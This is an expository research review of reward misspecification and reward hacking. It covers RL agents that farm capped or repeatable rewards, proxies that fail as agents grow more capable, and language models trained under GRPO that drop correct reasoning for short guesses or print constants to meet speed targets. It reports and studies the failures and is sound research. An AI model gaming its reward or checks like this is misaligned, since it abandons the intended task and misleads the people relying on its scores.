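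Only 30 per cent of the participants said anything about rewards accumulating. P23 did, and remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake because the agent would rather collect it at the water than look for food. Yet P23's own reward was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which pays 0.5 for that very state and fails when food and water are in opposite corners. (The remark may have come too late, since participants also answered questions after submitting.)

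### Paying for a state because of where it leads

P25 was right that freedom from thirst is valuable, because an agent that is hungry but not thirsty can soon eat, perhaps many times in a row. But a state's value is the return the agent can expect from there on if it acts well, while its reward is only what the agent receives for being there now. A designer who rewards a state because it leads to success is confusing reward with value.

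Rewards of this kind are common in autonomous driving. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications rewarded behaviour that tends to accompany good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. One team acknowledged that its simulated racing car failed to take the best racing line partly because the reward kept it in the centre of the track.

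Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, worked out how much damage a small amount of conflation can do. Let $r$ be the true reward and $V_*$ the value of each state under the best policy. (They judge policies by average reward per step, so $V_*$ counts how far future rewards exceed that average.) A designer's reward $\hat{r}$ conflates the two if, after rescaling by some $c > 0$ and shifting by some constant $k$, it is a mixture of them:

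$$c\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)r + \beta V_*$$

The number $\beta$, above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. At $\beta = 1$, the designer pays for value alone.

The example has three states. The agent gets 0 in a common state, −1 on a stepping stone and a large reward $M$ at the goal. From the common state, an attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$, so the agent usually spends a long time there. From the stepping stone, it can stay or move straight to the goal. From the goal, it always returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns an average of $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$ per step.

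Suppose $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. Always moving then earns 0.97 a step. The stepping stone has a reward of −1, but its value is about 97 higher than the common state's because the goal is one move away. Mixing in slightly more than 2 per cent of value raises the stepping stone's reward from −1 to about 1. The agent can collect that reward on every step by staying there, while always moving now earns 0.99. The best policy under the designer's reward is therefore to stop one move short of the goal and stay there. That policy's true average reward is −1 a step, the lowest possible in this environment.

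Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but they expect the problem wherever the agent can't visit the highly rewarded states often and can easily linger in states that have high value but little true reward. This conjecture is plausible. Hungry Thirsty meets the second condition, since the agent can stay at the water indefinitely. It meets the first only partly, because the agent can eat about ten times between drinks, which may be why many participants' rewards still worked in the easier layouts.

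Potential-based shaping avoids this error because it pays only for changes in value, so staying on the stepping stone earns nothing extra.

Learning the reward from people's choices, instead of writing it by hand, can introduce the same error. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and choose them for her health, and an assistant that sees only the choice can't tell. A common learning method assumes that people compare short stretches of behaviour by the rewards within them. If people also consider where each stretch leads, the method can treat value as reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between single moves that together link all the states, the learned reward is exactly $V_*$ plus a constant. They cite earlier work by Ibarz and colleagues on the video game Montezuma's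 Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung.

### Tuning to the learner

Designers probably catch the crudest errors by trial and error, since an agent that stands at the water for 200 steps is easy to notice. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving rewards and suggest that the designers had already removed them by tuning. But an agent's behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm, its settings and the length of training, so a designer who adjusts the weights until the behaviour looks right may be fitting them to the learner rather than the task.

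Booth and colleagues measured this by training Q-learning agents in Hungry Thirsty on 5,196 different rewards. They ranked the rewards by how often the agents were fed during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the setting made no difference to the ranking, and 0 would mean the two rankings were unrelated. The correlation was 0.11 between two learning rates (how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates) and 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by participants. The highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25, and most were close to zero. With one of these rewards, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], agents trained with the DDQN algorithm were fed on about 46 steps per episode, while agents trained with A2C were almost never fed.

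These rankings reflect how well agents learn in a limited time, so a reward can rank low because agents learn from it slowly, even if it encodes the right task. This makes it hard for designers to compare weights, because when one set appears to beat another, the result may be very weak evidence of which would be better with a different learner or a longer run.

Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68 per cent) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. P20, for instance, replaced [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] with [−5, 15, 5, 100]. Under DDQN, the agent was fed for about 28 steps per episode with the discarded reward and about 0.2 with the replacement.

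The 68 per cent is less solid than the 53 per cent. A discarded reward counted as clearly better if it led by at least 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes under just one algorithm. That is a lead of only 4 steps per 200-step episode. The test also left out the algorithm settings that the participants had chosen, so it shows that their final rewards often transferred badly, but not that they were bad choices for the participants' own setup. Both figures come from an hour's work on one small task. A professional team with weeks to work might do better, though few real tasks have only four numbers to choose and a metric that everyone agrees on.

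Knox and colleagues also warn that designers probably train the final agent for longer than the agents they used for tuning, so an exploit that takes a long time to discover would appear only after the designer had stopped adjusting the weights. They still consider trial and error reasonable when the designer is tuning a shaping reward that is kept separate from the true one, or when watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what the task metric should be. Of the driving publications they examined closely, they judged that eight used shaping, and none of those eight kept the two rewards separate.

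### Do language models write better rewards?

Language models can now write and tune reward functions. Usually, a model writes reward code from a description of the task, an agent trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. There is good reason to expect models to do this better than people, because they were trained on a great deal of reward code and can try far more than four rewards in an hour.

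*RF-Agent* (2026) gives some evidence that this works on tasks the model is unlikely to have seen solved. In one of them, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant has to lie down on its back. Agents trained only on the success signal scored 0.12, while agents trained on rewards written by GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.59 and 0.73, depending on the search method. There was no expert-designed reward to compare against, so the result doesn't show whether the model writes better rewards than a person.

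Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, found a less encouraging pattern when they asked several systems to write a complete training setup for a robot, including the reward. When Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to make Ant walk forward, its setups ran without errors in nine of ten trials, but none produced an agent that met the success criteria. The researchers then inspected failed setups by hand. In several, auxiliary terms obscured the main objective. One reward for Ant was, in simplified notation,

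$$r = 2vhu + 0.8u + 0.5h + 0.4z - \text{penalties}$$

where $v$ is forward speed and $h$, $u$ and $z$ measure how well the robot keeps its heading, its upright posture and its height. The penalties cover sideways and vertical movement, jumping, sinking too low and ending the episode early.

Suppose $h$, $u$ and $z$ each run from 0 to 1. A robot that stands still in a perfect posture earns 1.7 a step. A beginner that lurches forward at a speed of 0.5, with heading and uprightness both at 0.5 and height at 1, earns 1.3 before penalties, of which only 0.25 is for moving. The reward therefore favours standing still over the clumsy walking from which a good gait might develop. A perfect walk at a speed of 1 would earn 3.7, so the optimal policy may well be to walk. The assumption that the auxiliary reward is no easier to earn than the primary one fails here.

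This explanation fits the failures but is not proven. Je-Gal and colleagues chose the cases as examples, and they were comparing other systems with their own, which succeeded in nine of ten Ant trials. Their system differs in many ways besides the reward, so the difference in performance doesn't isolate the effect of the auxiliary terms. They also report that some of their system's remaining failures came from badly balanced weights, which a task description in ordinary language barely constrains. A request to walk forward without falling implies both speed and stability but doesn't specify how much of one to trade for the other, so the model has to rely on its own prior, as a person would.

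More rounds of revision could in principle correct that prior, but the loop shares some weaknesses with tuning by hand. The procedure in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* evaluates each reward after a short probe run, lets the model rewrite it after a diagnosis of the failure, and runs full training only at the end. This saves compute, but the test runs still differ from the final run, which was a concern for Knox and colleagues.

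Short tests can also favour the wrong reward. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly on a different reward and compared the results by a common measure. On FrankaCabinet, a simulated robot-arm task where success is rare at first, early comparisons were unstable or favoured a reward that gave frequent hints. A reward closer to the task became a stable winner only later. A designer who compares rewards while the agent is still weak may therefore pick whichever one is easy for an unskilled agent to earn. In one set of rewards written by a language model, training directly on the later reward reached a peak success of 0.211, against 0.639 when the agent first had a short warm-up on another reward. In a second set, the figures were 0.145 and 0.207. Wu and colleagues don't recommend a fixed warm-up in general, because the gains differed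 so much and each condition had eight runs.

The broadest test so far is *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which reimplemented published methods in a common framework and compared six of them, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. Of 30 variations in the design loop, only four clearly helped, including judging each reward by task success. Further rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjusted the coefficients.

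The same work measured whether revision brought the rewards closer to each benchmark's reference reward, which the model never saw. It used a distance that is 0 when two rewards lead to the same optimal policies. On ten robot-manipulation tasks, the methods' rewards scored about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, so the model's first guess was already fairly good. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10. The search found better policies without getting closer to the reference reward, much as Booth's participants could improve their agents without encoding the task. However, the measurement covers only states that a competent agent visits, and an exploit may lie elsewhere.

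A reference reward can itself be a poor standard. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward for walking or crawling, but two of the researchers judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. Policies that the researchers scripted to hop facing backwards or rock in place earned comparable scores. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Methods that choose between candidates by reference reward would keep such policies, however many rounds they ran.

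## Which simulated agents have over-collected, and by how much?

The boat in CoastRunners could collect unlimited reward from its targets. An obvious safeguard is to cap the total auxiliary reward below the reward for completing the task, so that completing it is always worth more. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a capped reward on small puzzle-solving agents and found that under some settings most of them still neglected the task.

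### A reward with a ceiling

In the main puzzle, DoorKey, an agent on a small grid must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The primary reward is nearly 1 for a fast solution, 0.1 for a solution at the step limit and 0 if the agent never reaches the goal.

The auxiliary reward imitates appetites such as hunger. The agent has three needs (to explore, to grasp and to open), each a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount at every step. Seeing a new view of the grid lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up an object lowers the need to grasp by up to 1, and opening or closing the door does the same for the need to open. The sum of the squared needs is the drive $D$, and the agent earns whatever it takes off the drive:

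$$R_A = D_t - D_{t+1}, \qquad D = h_{\text{explore}}^2 + h_{\text{grasp}}^2 + h_{\text{open}}^2$$

A reward like this is called homeostatic because it rewards the agent for returning to a resting state. If needs grow by 1/40 a step, the agent's need to grasp climbs from 0 to 0.25 in the ten steps after it picks up the key, which reduces its total reward by $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. If it drops the key during those steps and picks it up again at the end, it regains the 0.0625, so the loop yields no net reward.

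Over a whole episode, the gains and losses cancel except for the drive at the start and the drive at the end. Three needs of 0.5 give a starting drive of 0.75, so no agent can collect more than 0.75 in satiation reward, however it behaves. (This resembles potential-based shaping, but the differences leave out $\gamma$ and the drive need not be zero at the end, so the reward can still change which policy is best.)

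An agent that never reaches the goal therefore scores at most 0.75. After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the puzzle and found that each had a route to the goal scoring more than 0.75 at every growth rate used in training. At the fastest rate, 1/20, the shortest route scored 0.75 or less on 35 layouts, but adding one drop and pick-up raised the worst score to 0.966. The best policy always solves the puzzle, so a designer who considered only incentives would not have expected the agent to fail.

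### Agents that kept picking up the key

Metoyer trained agents with PPO, using a different random seed for each run, and counted a run as farming if the agent failed to solve the puzzle reliably and averaged more than five rewarded repeats per episode. Solving DoorKey takes one pick-up.

| Growth of needs per step | Farming runs |
|---|---|
| 1/640 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/80 | 0 of 10 |
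| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |
| 1/20 | 9 of 10 |

The fractions in the first column are the speed at which needs return. To vary the size of the bonus instead, Metoyer kept growth at 1/40 and set the weight $w$ on the satiation reward to 0.5, 1 and 2. The agents farmed in 6, 9 and 12 of 20 runs, respectively. Farming increased with the weight, as one would expect, though the differences are small for samples of 20.

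Metoyer registered three comparisons in advance to test whether farming rises with growth. Two came out as predicted, with more farming at 1/20 than at 1/80 and more at 1/30 than at 1/40. The difference between 1/60 and 1/40 was not statistically significant. The zeros at 1/640 and 1/160 belong to a later round, which had no registered test of this trend. The predictions also deserve slightly less trust than formally preregistered ones, because only Metoyer's own records show when he fixed them.

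The farming agents at 1/20 used all 640 steps in the recorded episodes, and 48 to 63 per cent of their actions were attempts to pick up or drop something. They kept the need to grasp low but left the other two needs near their maximum, so their satiation reward was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. On every layout checked, some route to the goal gives a total reward of at least 1.212 without discounting. The goal itself gives at most 1, so at least 0.2 of that total is satiation reward. These agents therefore over-collected pick-ups but got less auxiliary reward than they could have by solving the puzzle.

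Unlike the CoastRunners reward, which scored circling highest, the DoorKey reward ranked the policies correctly. The failure came from assuming that the auxiliary reward is no easier to earn than the primary one. An untrained agent is rewarded immediately for a pick-up but rarely completes the sequence of actions needed to reach the goal.

Farming depended heavily on one PPO setting. PPO uses advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the agent expected, and a common option rescales them in each batch to a standard spread. In a batch where the agent never reached the goal, rescaling can magnify the small differences that pick-ups make. At 1/40, agents farmed in 27 of 60 runs with this option on and in none with it off. Metoyer found this by accident and then registered a repeat, in which agents farmed in 9 of 20 runs with the option on and 0 of 20 with it off.

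Turning rescaling off isn't a general fix. Agents trained on the primary reward alone never learned DoorKey without rescaling, while 11 of 20 learned it with rescaling. Turning it off also didn't help when the reward had no upper limit. When Metoyer gave a fixed bonus for every pick-up, all 20 runs kept collecting it even without rescaling, at about 297 pick-ups per episode. They earned about 77 from the bonus, compared with at most 1 for reaching the goal. When he rewarded each event only once, all 20 runs solved the puzzle.

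Farming also did not appear in a second puzzle, KeyCorridor, where the agent unlocks a door to fetch a ball. Metoyer had predicted 12 farming runs out of 20 at a growth rate of 1/20, but found none at that rate or at two slower ones, and every run solved the puzzle. Agents did make repeated pick-ups early in training, with a median peak of 28 per episode at the fastest rate, but they later stopped.

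Finding the goal early doesn't seem to explain why KeyCorridor agents avoided the farming habit, although they did learn that puzzle quickly. Metoyer tested this explanation in DoorKey by starting some agents in the goal room early in training. These agents farmed in 10 of 20 runs, compared with 9 of 20 for agents without this help.

A formula didn't predict farming either. Metoyer calculated how much discounted drive an agent saves by picking up the key repeatedly instead of once, and expected more farming when the saving was larger. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.95 cut the saving by nearly two-thirds, but 7 of 10 runs farmed at both values.

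In other runs, Metoyer gave the agent an action that set all its needs to zero. Using it is reward tampering rather than over-collection, but the outcome was worse. Agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, against 71 of 80 on the same seeds without the action. The best policy would have used the action once or twice and then gone on to the goal. The trained agents instead acted almost at random and still collected over 90 per cent of the ceiling, so they had little more to gain from satiation. With a penalty of 0.1 per use, agents solved the task again in all 20 runs, but with a penalty of 0.01 they did so in only 3.

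All these results come from one learning algorithm, small networks and two grid puzzles. They show that capping rewards doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't show how often capped rewards fail elsewhere.

### Nine faulty rewards and stronger agents

Metoyer mostly varied the reward and kept the learner fixed. Earlier, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had mainly varied the learner. They wrote nine faulty rewards, called proxies, and trained agents of different capability on them. They then scored the agents by a true reward, which served as the task metric.

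The experiments used four environments. In a traffic simulator, the agent drives one or more cars among others that imitate human drivers. In a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, the agent tightens or relaxes social distancing rules. In a simulation of type 1 diabetes, the agent gives a patient insulin. The fourth environment is the Atari game Riverraid, where the agent flies a plane over a river.

Pan and colleagues sorted the proxies by what was wrong with them. Four were misweighted, like P25's reward in Hungry Thirsty. A proxy with the wrong ontology uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed to represent short commutes. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing in too small an area. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

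Enlarging the agents' networks lowered the true reward for five of the nine proxies. Three of those five had the wrong ontology, one had the wrong scope and only one was misweighted:

| Environment | True aims | Term given too little weight | Did true reward fall in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
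| COVID-19 | Balance of health, economy and politics | Health | No |
| Riverraid | Good play with smooth movement | Smooth movement | No |

A wrong reward weight can be harmless until an agent is skilled enough to exploit it. In an invented example, the true reward subtracts 1 point for each lane change, but the proxy subtracts only 0.1. A clumsy driving agent gains no time by changing lanes, so it stays in its lane under either reward. A skilled agent saves commuting time worth 0.5 points with each change, so each change raises the proxy by 0.4 and lowers the true reward by 0.5.

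The Riverraid result changes if capability means longer training instead of a larger network. As training went on, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell. So two of the four misweighted proxies failed on at least one measure of capability.

These cases are weaker evidence about auxiliary rewards than the label suggests. In the traffic and Riverraid examples, the proxy gives too little weight to a side consideration, so the agent pursues the main aim too hard. This is the opposite of neglecting the task to collect an auxiliary reward. The COVID-19 example comes closest to that failure because its proxy undervalues health, but the true reward did not fall in that case.

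### Why the true reward dropped suddenly

In four of the five failures, the true reward fell sharply at a particular model size, a drop Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. The clearest example was a highway-merging task in which the proxy reward used average speed instead of commuting time. Smaller models merged and slightly slowed the traffic behind them. Larger models stopped their car on the ramp, which left the highway clear.

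A made-up example shows why that scores well. If one self-driving car merges among 19 others and all 20 travel at 10 metres per second, the average speed is 10. If it stops and the others speed up to 12, the average is 11.4. The proxy improves even though one car never arrives and its delay raises the average commute time.

The change is probably sudden because the agent is choosing between two distinct behaviours. A car can merge or wait, and a hesitant merge may slow traffic more than either. Small gains in skill can change the value of each option gradually, but the agent's behaviour switches once waiting has the higher value, much as the best policy jumped from the sprint to circling when $w$ passed 1. A designer who extrapolates from tests on a small model would miss the switch.

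The COVID-19 failure can be described as either a wrong ontology or a wrong weight, because leaving a term out of the reward is the same as giving it a weight of zero. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reuses this environment and gives the proxy's weights: 10 for infections, 0.1 for keeping restrictions low and 0.01 for changing them smoothly. The true reward adds political cost with a weight of 10, the same as infections. Pan and colleagues found that larger models imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. But this meant restricting people before there were visible signs of an outbreak, which the true reward penalizes as politically costly.

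In the diabetes environment, the true reward was the patient's expected cost, but the proxy measured only health risk. Larger models reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than smaller ones, but they also gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so one visit costs about as much as 4,200 units. The larger models' treatment still cost more overall. Whether that counts as a failure depends heavily on the metric, since a patient who could easily afford the insulin might prefer their treatment.

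Pan and colleagues acknowledge that model size is a rough measure of capability, so they tried others. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration lowered its true reward and left its proxy reward about the same. Giving the COVID-19 agent better information through more testing for infections also slightly lowered its true reward.

They also checked whether the proxies were simply bad measures of the true reward. Most correlated strongly and positively with it, even in agents that exploited them, but the speed proxy in the merging task was an exception. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) later found a correlation in the traffic, COVID-19 and diabetes environments under an ordinary policy. The two traffic results are compatible because the correlation depends on which situations a policy visits. High average speed goes with short commutes when every car is trying to get through.

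A reward term with a small weight may still do harm. The 2026 work on robust optimisation uses a traffic reward in which headway, the gap between a car and the one in front, has a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for speed and acceleration. Its analysis nevertheless suggests that headway is the component most exposed to reward hacking.

### Repeated rewards in games

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that stronger agents make faulty rewards more dangerous, but some of the best-known loops in Atari games suggest the opposite. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained agents on 61 games with the score as the reward. In Bank Heist, a bonus reappeared whenever the agent changed level, and the agent spent all of training collecting it repeatedly. They saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

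The assumption that an agent can't earn the same reward repeatedly did not hold in Bank Heist, but that doesn't fully explain the loop. Toromanoff and colleagues call the loop sub-optimal because the agent failed to reach a good score. As in DoorKey, the agent settled for an easily found reward when a better one was available. A stronger learner might well escape such a loop, but in CoastRunners it would only circle more efficiently.

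Toromanoff and colleagues also describe a case where the training software distorted the relative weights of the rewards. It clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, a common way to keep learning stable across games with very different scores. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1. The agent learned to avoid strikes and spares and knock the pins down one by one.

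The same setting could undo a carefully chosen $w$. In the earlier example, with a finish worth 10 and $\gamma = 0.99$, circling was the best policy only if the reappearing item was worth more than 0.31, so an item worth 0.1 was harmless. Clipping the finish to 1 while leaving the item at 0.1 lowers that limit to 0.031, which makes circling the best policy.

More recent cases appear in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, most told by the researchers involved. The accounts help show what went wrong, but they rarely give counts, and people remember striking failures better than dull successes.

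Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, where progress takes thousands of actions and is seldom rewarded. He therefore rewarded the agent for reaching screens that differed enough from those it had already seen, assuming that a new image meant a new place. This got the agent out of the first room, but it then stayed in a part of the starting town where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Whidden fixed the problem by requiring a larger difference for a reward, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

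NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game, has a similar problem. To win, an agent must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Agents win too rarely to learn from a reward for winning, so researchers commonly reward the game score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. Score rises with progress through the dungeon, but the designers wrongly assumed that it would be no easier to earn without progress.

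Mikayel Samvelyan gave a first-hand account of agents trained to fight small battles in StarCraft II. To help them learn, his team rewarded damage to an enemy's health or shields. But the shields of one of the game's races, the Protoss, grow back. When the agents could have finished off a Protoss unit, they let its shields recover and attacked again. The team had assumed that agents could earn the reward for damage only once.

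Subtracting the same number of points each time a shield grows back would bring the net reward for that cycle to zero, as a penalty for riding away did for the bicycle. This would remove the incentive to keep an enemy alive, though the DoorKey agents kept picking up their key without any incentive to do so.

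## Why can a language model rewarded for being right and brief end up only brief?

A language model first learns to predict text. It then usually goes through further training, in which it answers questions, a program scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Long answers take longer to produce and read, so designers often add an auxiliary reward for brevity to the primary reward for being right. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the sum of these two rewards, and some stopped solving problems and learned to write only a guess.

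One test problem asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. A model trained only on correctness worked it out in 205 tokens (words or pieces of words) and correctly answered 4. The same model trained on the sum of a correctness reward and a brevity reward answered 1, in 8 tokens and with no working. The first reward checked the answer and the second counted tokens, and neither was faulty in itself. The failure came from how the designers combined them and how the training algorithm used the total.

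### Scoring answers against each other

That algorithm was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Dividing by $s$, called group standardisation, resembles the rescaling option that encouraged farming in DoorKey, but it is applied to each question separately.

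Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard question. One is right but long, four are short wrong guesses, and three are long and wrong. If being right and being short each earn 1 point, five answers earn 1 and three earn 0. Those five each get an advantage of 0.77, and the other three each get −1.29. The right answer is reinforced as much as each guess, but there are four guesses, so guessing is reinforced four times as much in total.

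### The two-reward model

Li and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which a language model faces one question and makes a single choice between giving up, aiming for brevity and aiming for correctness. The outcome depends on two probabilities. The compatibility $\eta$ is the chance that an answer is both right and short, and the primary success rate $\rho$ is the chance that an attempt at correctness succeeds in the remaining cases.

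| Behaviour | Right and short | Right but long | Short but wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Aim for brevity | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Aim for correctness | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

A model can always write a short answer, so aiming for brevity always earns the brevity reward, while aiming for correctness sometimes earns nothing. Consider a model that is good at the task, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$. If we simply add the two rewards, aiming for brevity earns $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.10$ on average, and aiming for correctness earns $0.1 \times 2 + 0.81 \times 1 = 1.01$. The gap of 0.09 is $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$, the chance that an attempt at correctness earns nothing.

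The theorem covers every symmetric rule (one whose total stays the same if the two rewards swap values) under which one success earns more than none and a second success never lowers the total. If $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1, GRPO drives the probability of aiming for brevity to 1 from any starting point. The proof follows the average update at each step and ignores random variation. In one calculation with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the policy started with a 45 per cent chance of aiming for correctness and a 5 per cent chance of aiming for brevity. Training first raised the chance of aiming for correctness, but the policy later shifted to aiming for brevity.

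Aiming for brevity has the highest expected total reward, so the theorem largely shows that GRPO finds the best policy for the reward it receives. Whether that is a failure depends on what the designer wanted. Suppose the true objective gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1. Aiming for brevity produces answers that are right 10 per cent of the time and always short, for an expected true reward of $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$. Aiming for correctness produces answers that are right 91 per cent of the time and short 10 per cent of the time, for an expected true reward of $0.9 \times 0.91 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \approx 0.83$.

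For any true weights $w_P$ on correctness and $w_A$ on brevity, aiming for correctness is better by

$$(1-\eta)(\rho w_P - w_A)$$

Choosing brevity is therefore a failure only if $\rho w_P > w_A$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, this means $\rho$ above about 0.11. If the model solves a problem less often than that, a designer with this objective should prefer the quick wrong answer, because the long attempt is nearly always wrong too. A designer who cares only about correctness should prefer the long attempt whenever $\rho$ is above 0.

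### Nine-token answers

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on difficult maths problems. The brevity reward was 1 for any answer under 200 tokens, and no answer could exceed 512. They measured performance on 1,498 other problems by pass@4, the share of problems on which at least one of four attempts is right.

| Qwen3-4B trained on | pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Answers both right and short |
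|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (base model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |

The model trained on correctness alone, with the same data and training budget, is a fairer baseline for the summed reward than the base model. It scored 0.634, while the model trained on the summed reward scored 0.220, a clear purpose violation. The summed reward did improve on the base model, but the base model's answers average 497 tokens, so the 512-token limit probably cut many of them off before they reached a conclusion.

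The sum-trained model was right on 20.7 per cent of single attempts, and three more attempts raised its success rate by only about one percentage point. Presumably it wrote much the same guess each time.

Three other auxiliary rewards had similar effects on Qwen3-4B:

| Auxiliary reward added | Base model | Correctness alone | Summed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer is negative | 0.076 | 0.634 | 0.041 |
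| Program runs in under 60 ms | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.350 |
| Program runs in under 3 ms | 0.459 | 0.593 | 0.108 |

The scores are again pass@4. The reward for negative answers, which nobody would want, imitates a flaw in an automatic marker. Only about 5 per cent of the problems have a negative answer, but after training on the sum, the model gave only negative answers. The 60 ms target is closer to something a programmer might ask for, and fast correct programs exist, but the model learned to write fast wrong ones. No correct program could meet the 3 ms target, yet 91 per cent of the trained model's programs did. One program from a smaller model printed a constant without reading its input. All three scores are below the base model's, so the doubt about the 512-token limit doesn't affect these results.

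### Wrong incentive or poor learning?

The average results of single attempts show whether Qwen3-4B, trained with the brevity reward, followed a wrong incentive, as in CoastRunners, or missed a policy that would have earned more reward, as in DoorKey. The last two columns below are calculated from the others.

| Trained on | Right | Short | Score with equal weights (1 and 1) | Score with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
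|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.503 | 0.199 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 0.207 | 1.000 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.20 | 0.28 |

When correctness and brevity have equal weight, bare guesses earn 1.21 and the longer solutions earn 0.70, so the reward is misweighted, as the theorem assumes. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the reward ranks the policies correctly, but training still produced a model that guesses. That model earned 0.28 on this reward, while a model of the same size trained on correctness earned 0.47. Like the DoorKey agents, it over-collected the easy reward, here brevity, and earned less in total.

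Even the equal-weight model probably missed a better policy. The brevity reward is the same for 199 tokens as for 9, so a model could use 199 tokens to reason and answer without losing any reward. Another version of Qwen3-4B, trained with a different rule described below, gave answers that were both right and short 33 per cent of the time. A model that matched this and kept all its other answers short would receive an average reward of at least 1.33. The simplified model can't represent this policy because its only options are a guaranteed short answer and an uncertain attempt at a correct one. Llama-3.1-8B did learn a similar policy. Under the summed reward, with a 128-token target, it kept its accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62 by reasoning within the limit, compared with 0.766 when trained on correctness alone.

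### Why a smaller weight may not help

Group standardisation can cancel the effect of lowering the weight on brevity, even though lowering it worked in the small examples earlier. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong and four of them are short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the long ones get 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the short answers get an advantage of $(0.1-0.05)/0.05 = 1$ and the long ones get −1. With a weight of 0.9, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.45 and the advantages are again 1 and −1, so on this question the model learns to be brief just as strongly at either weight.

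The weights matter again when the group contains a single right answer. In the earlier group of one long right answer, four short guesses and three long wrong answers, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the right answer an advantage of 2.61, the guesses −0.22 and the long wrong answers −0.58. Training discourages the guesses, though less than it discourages the long wrong answers.

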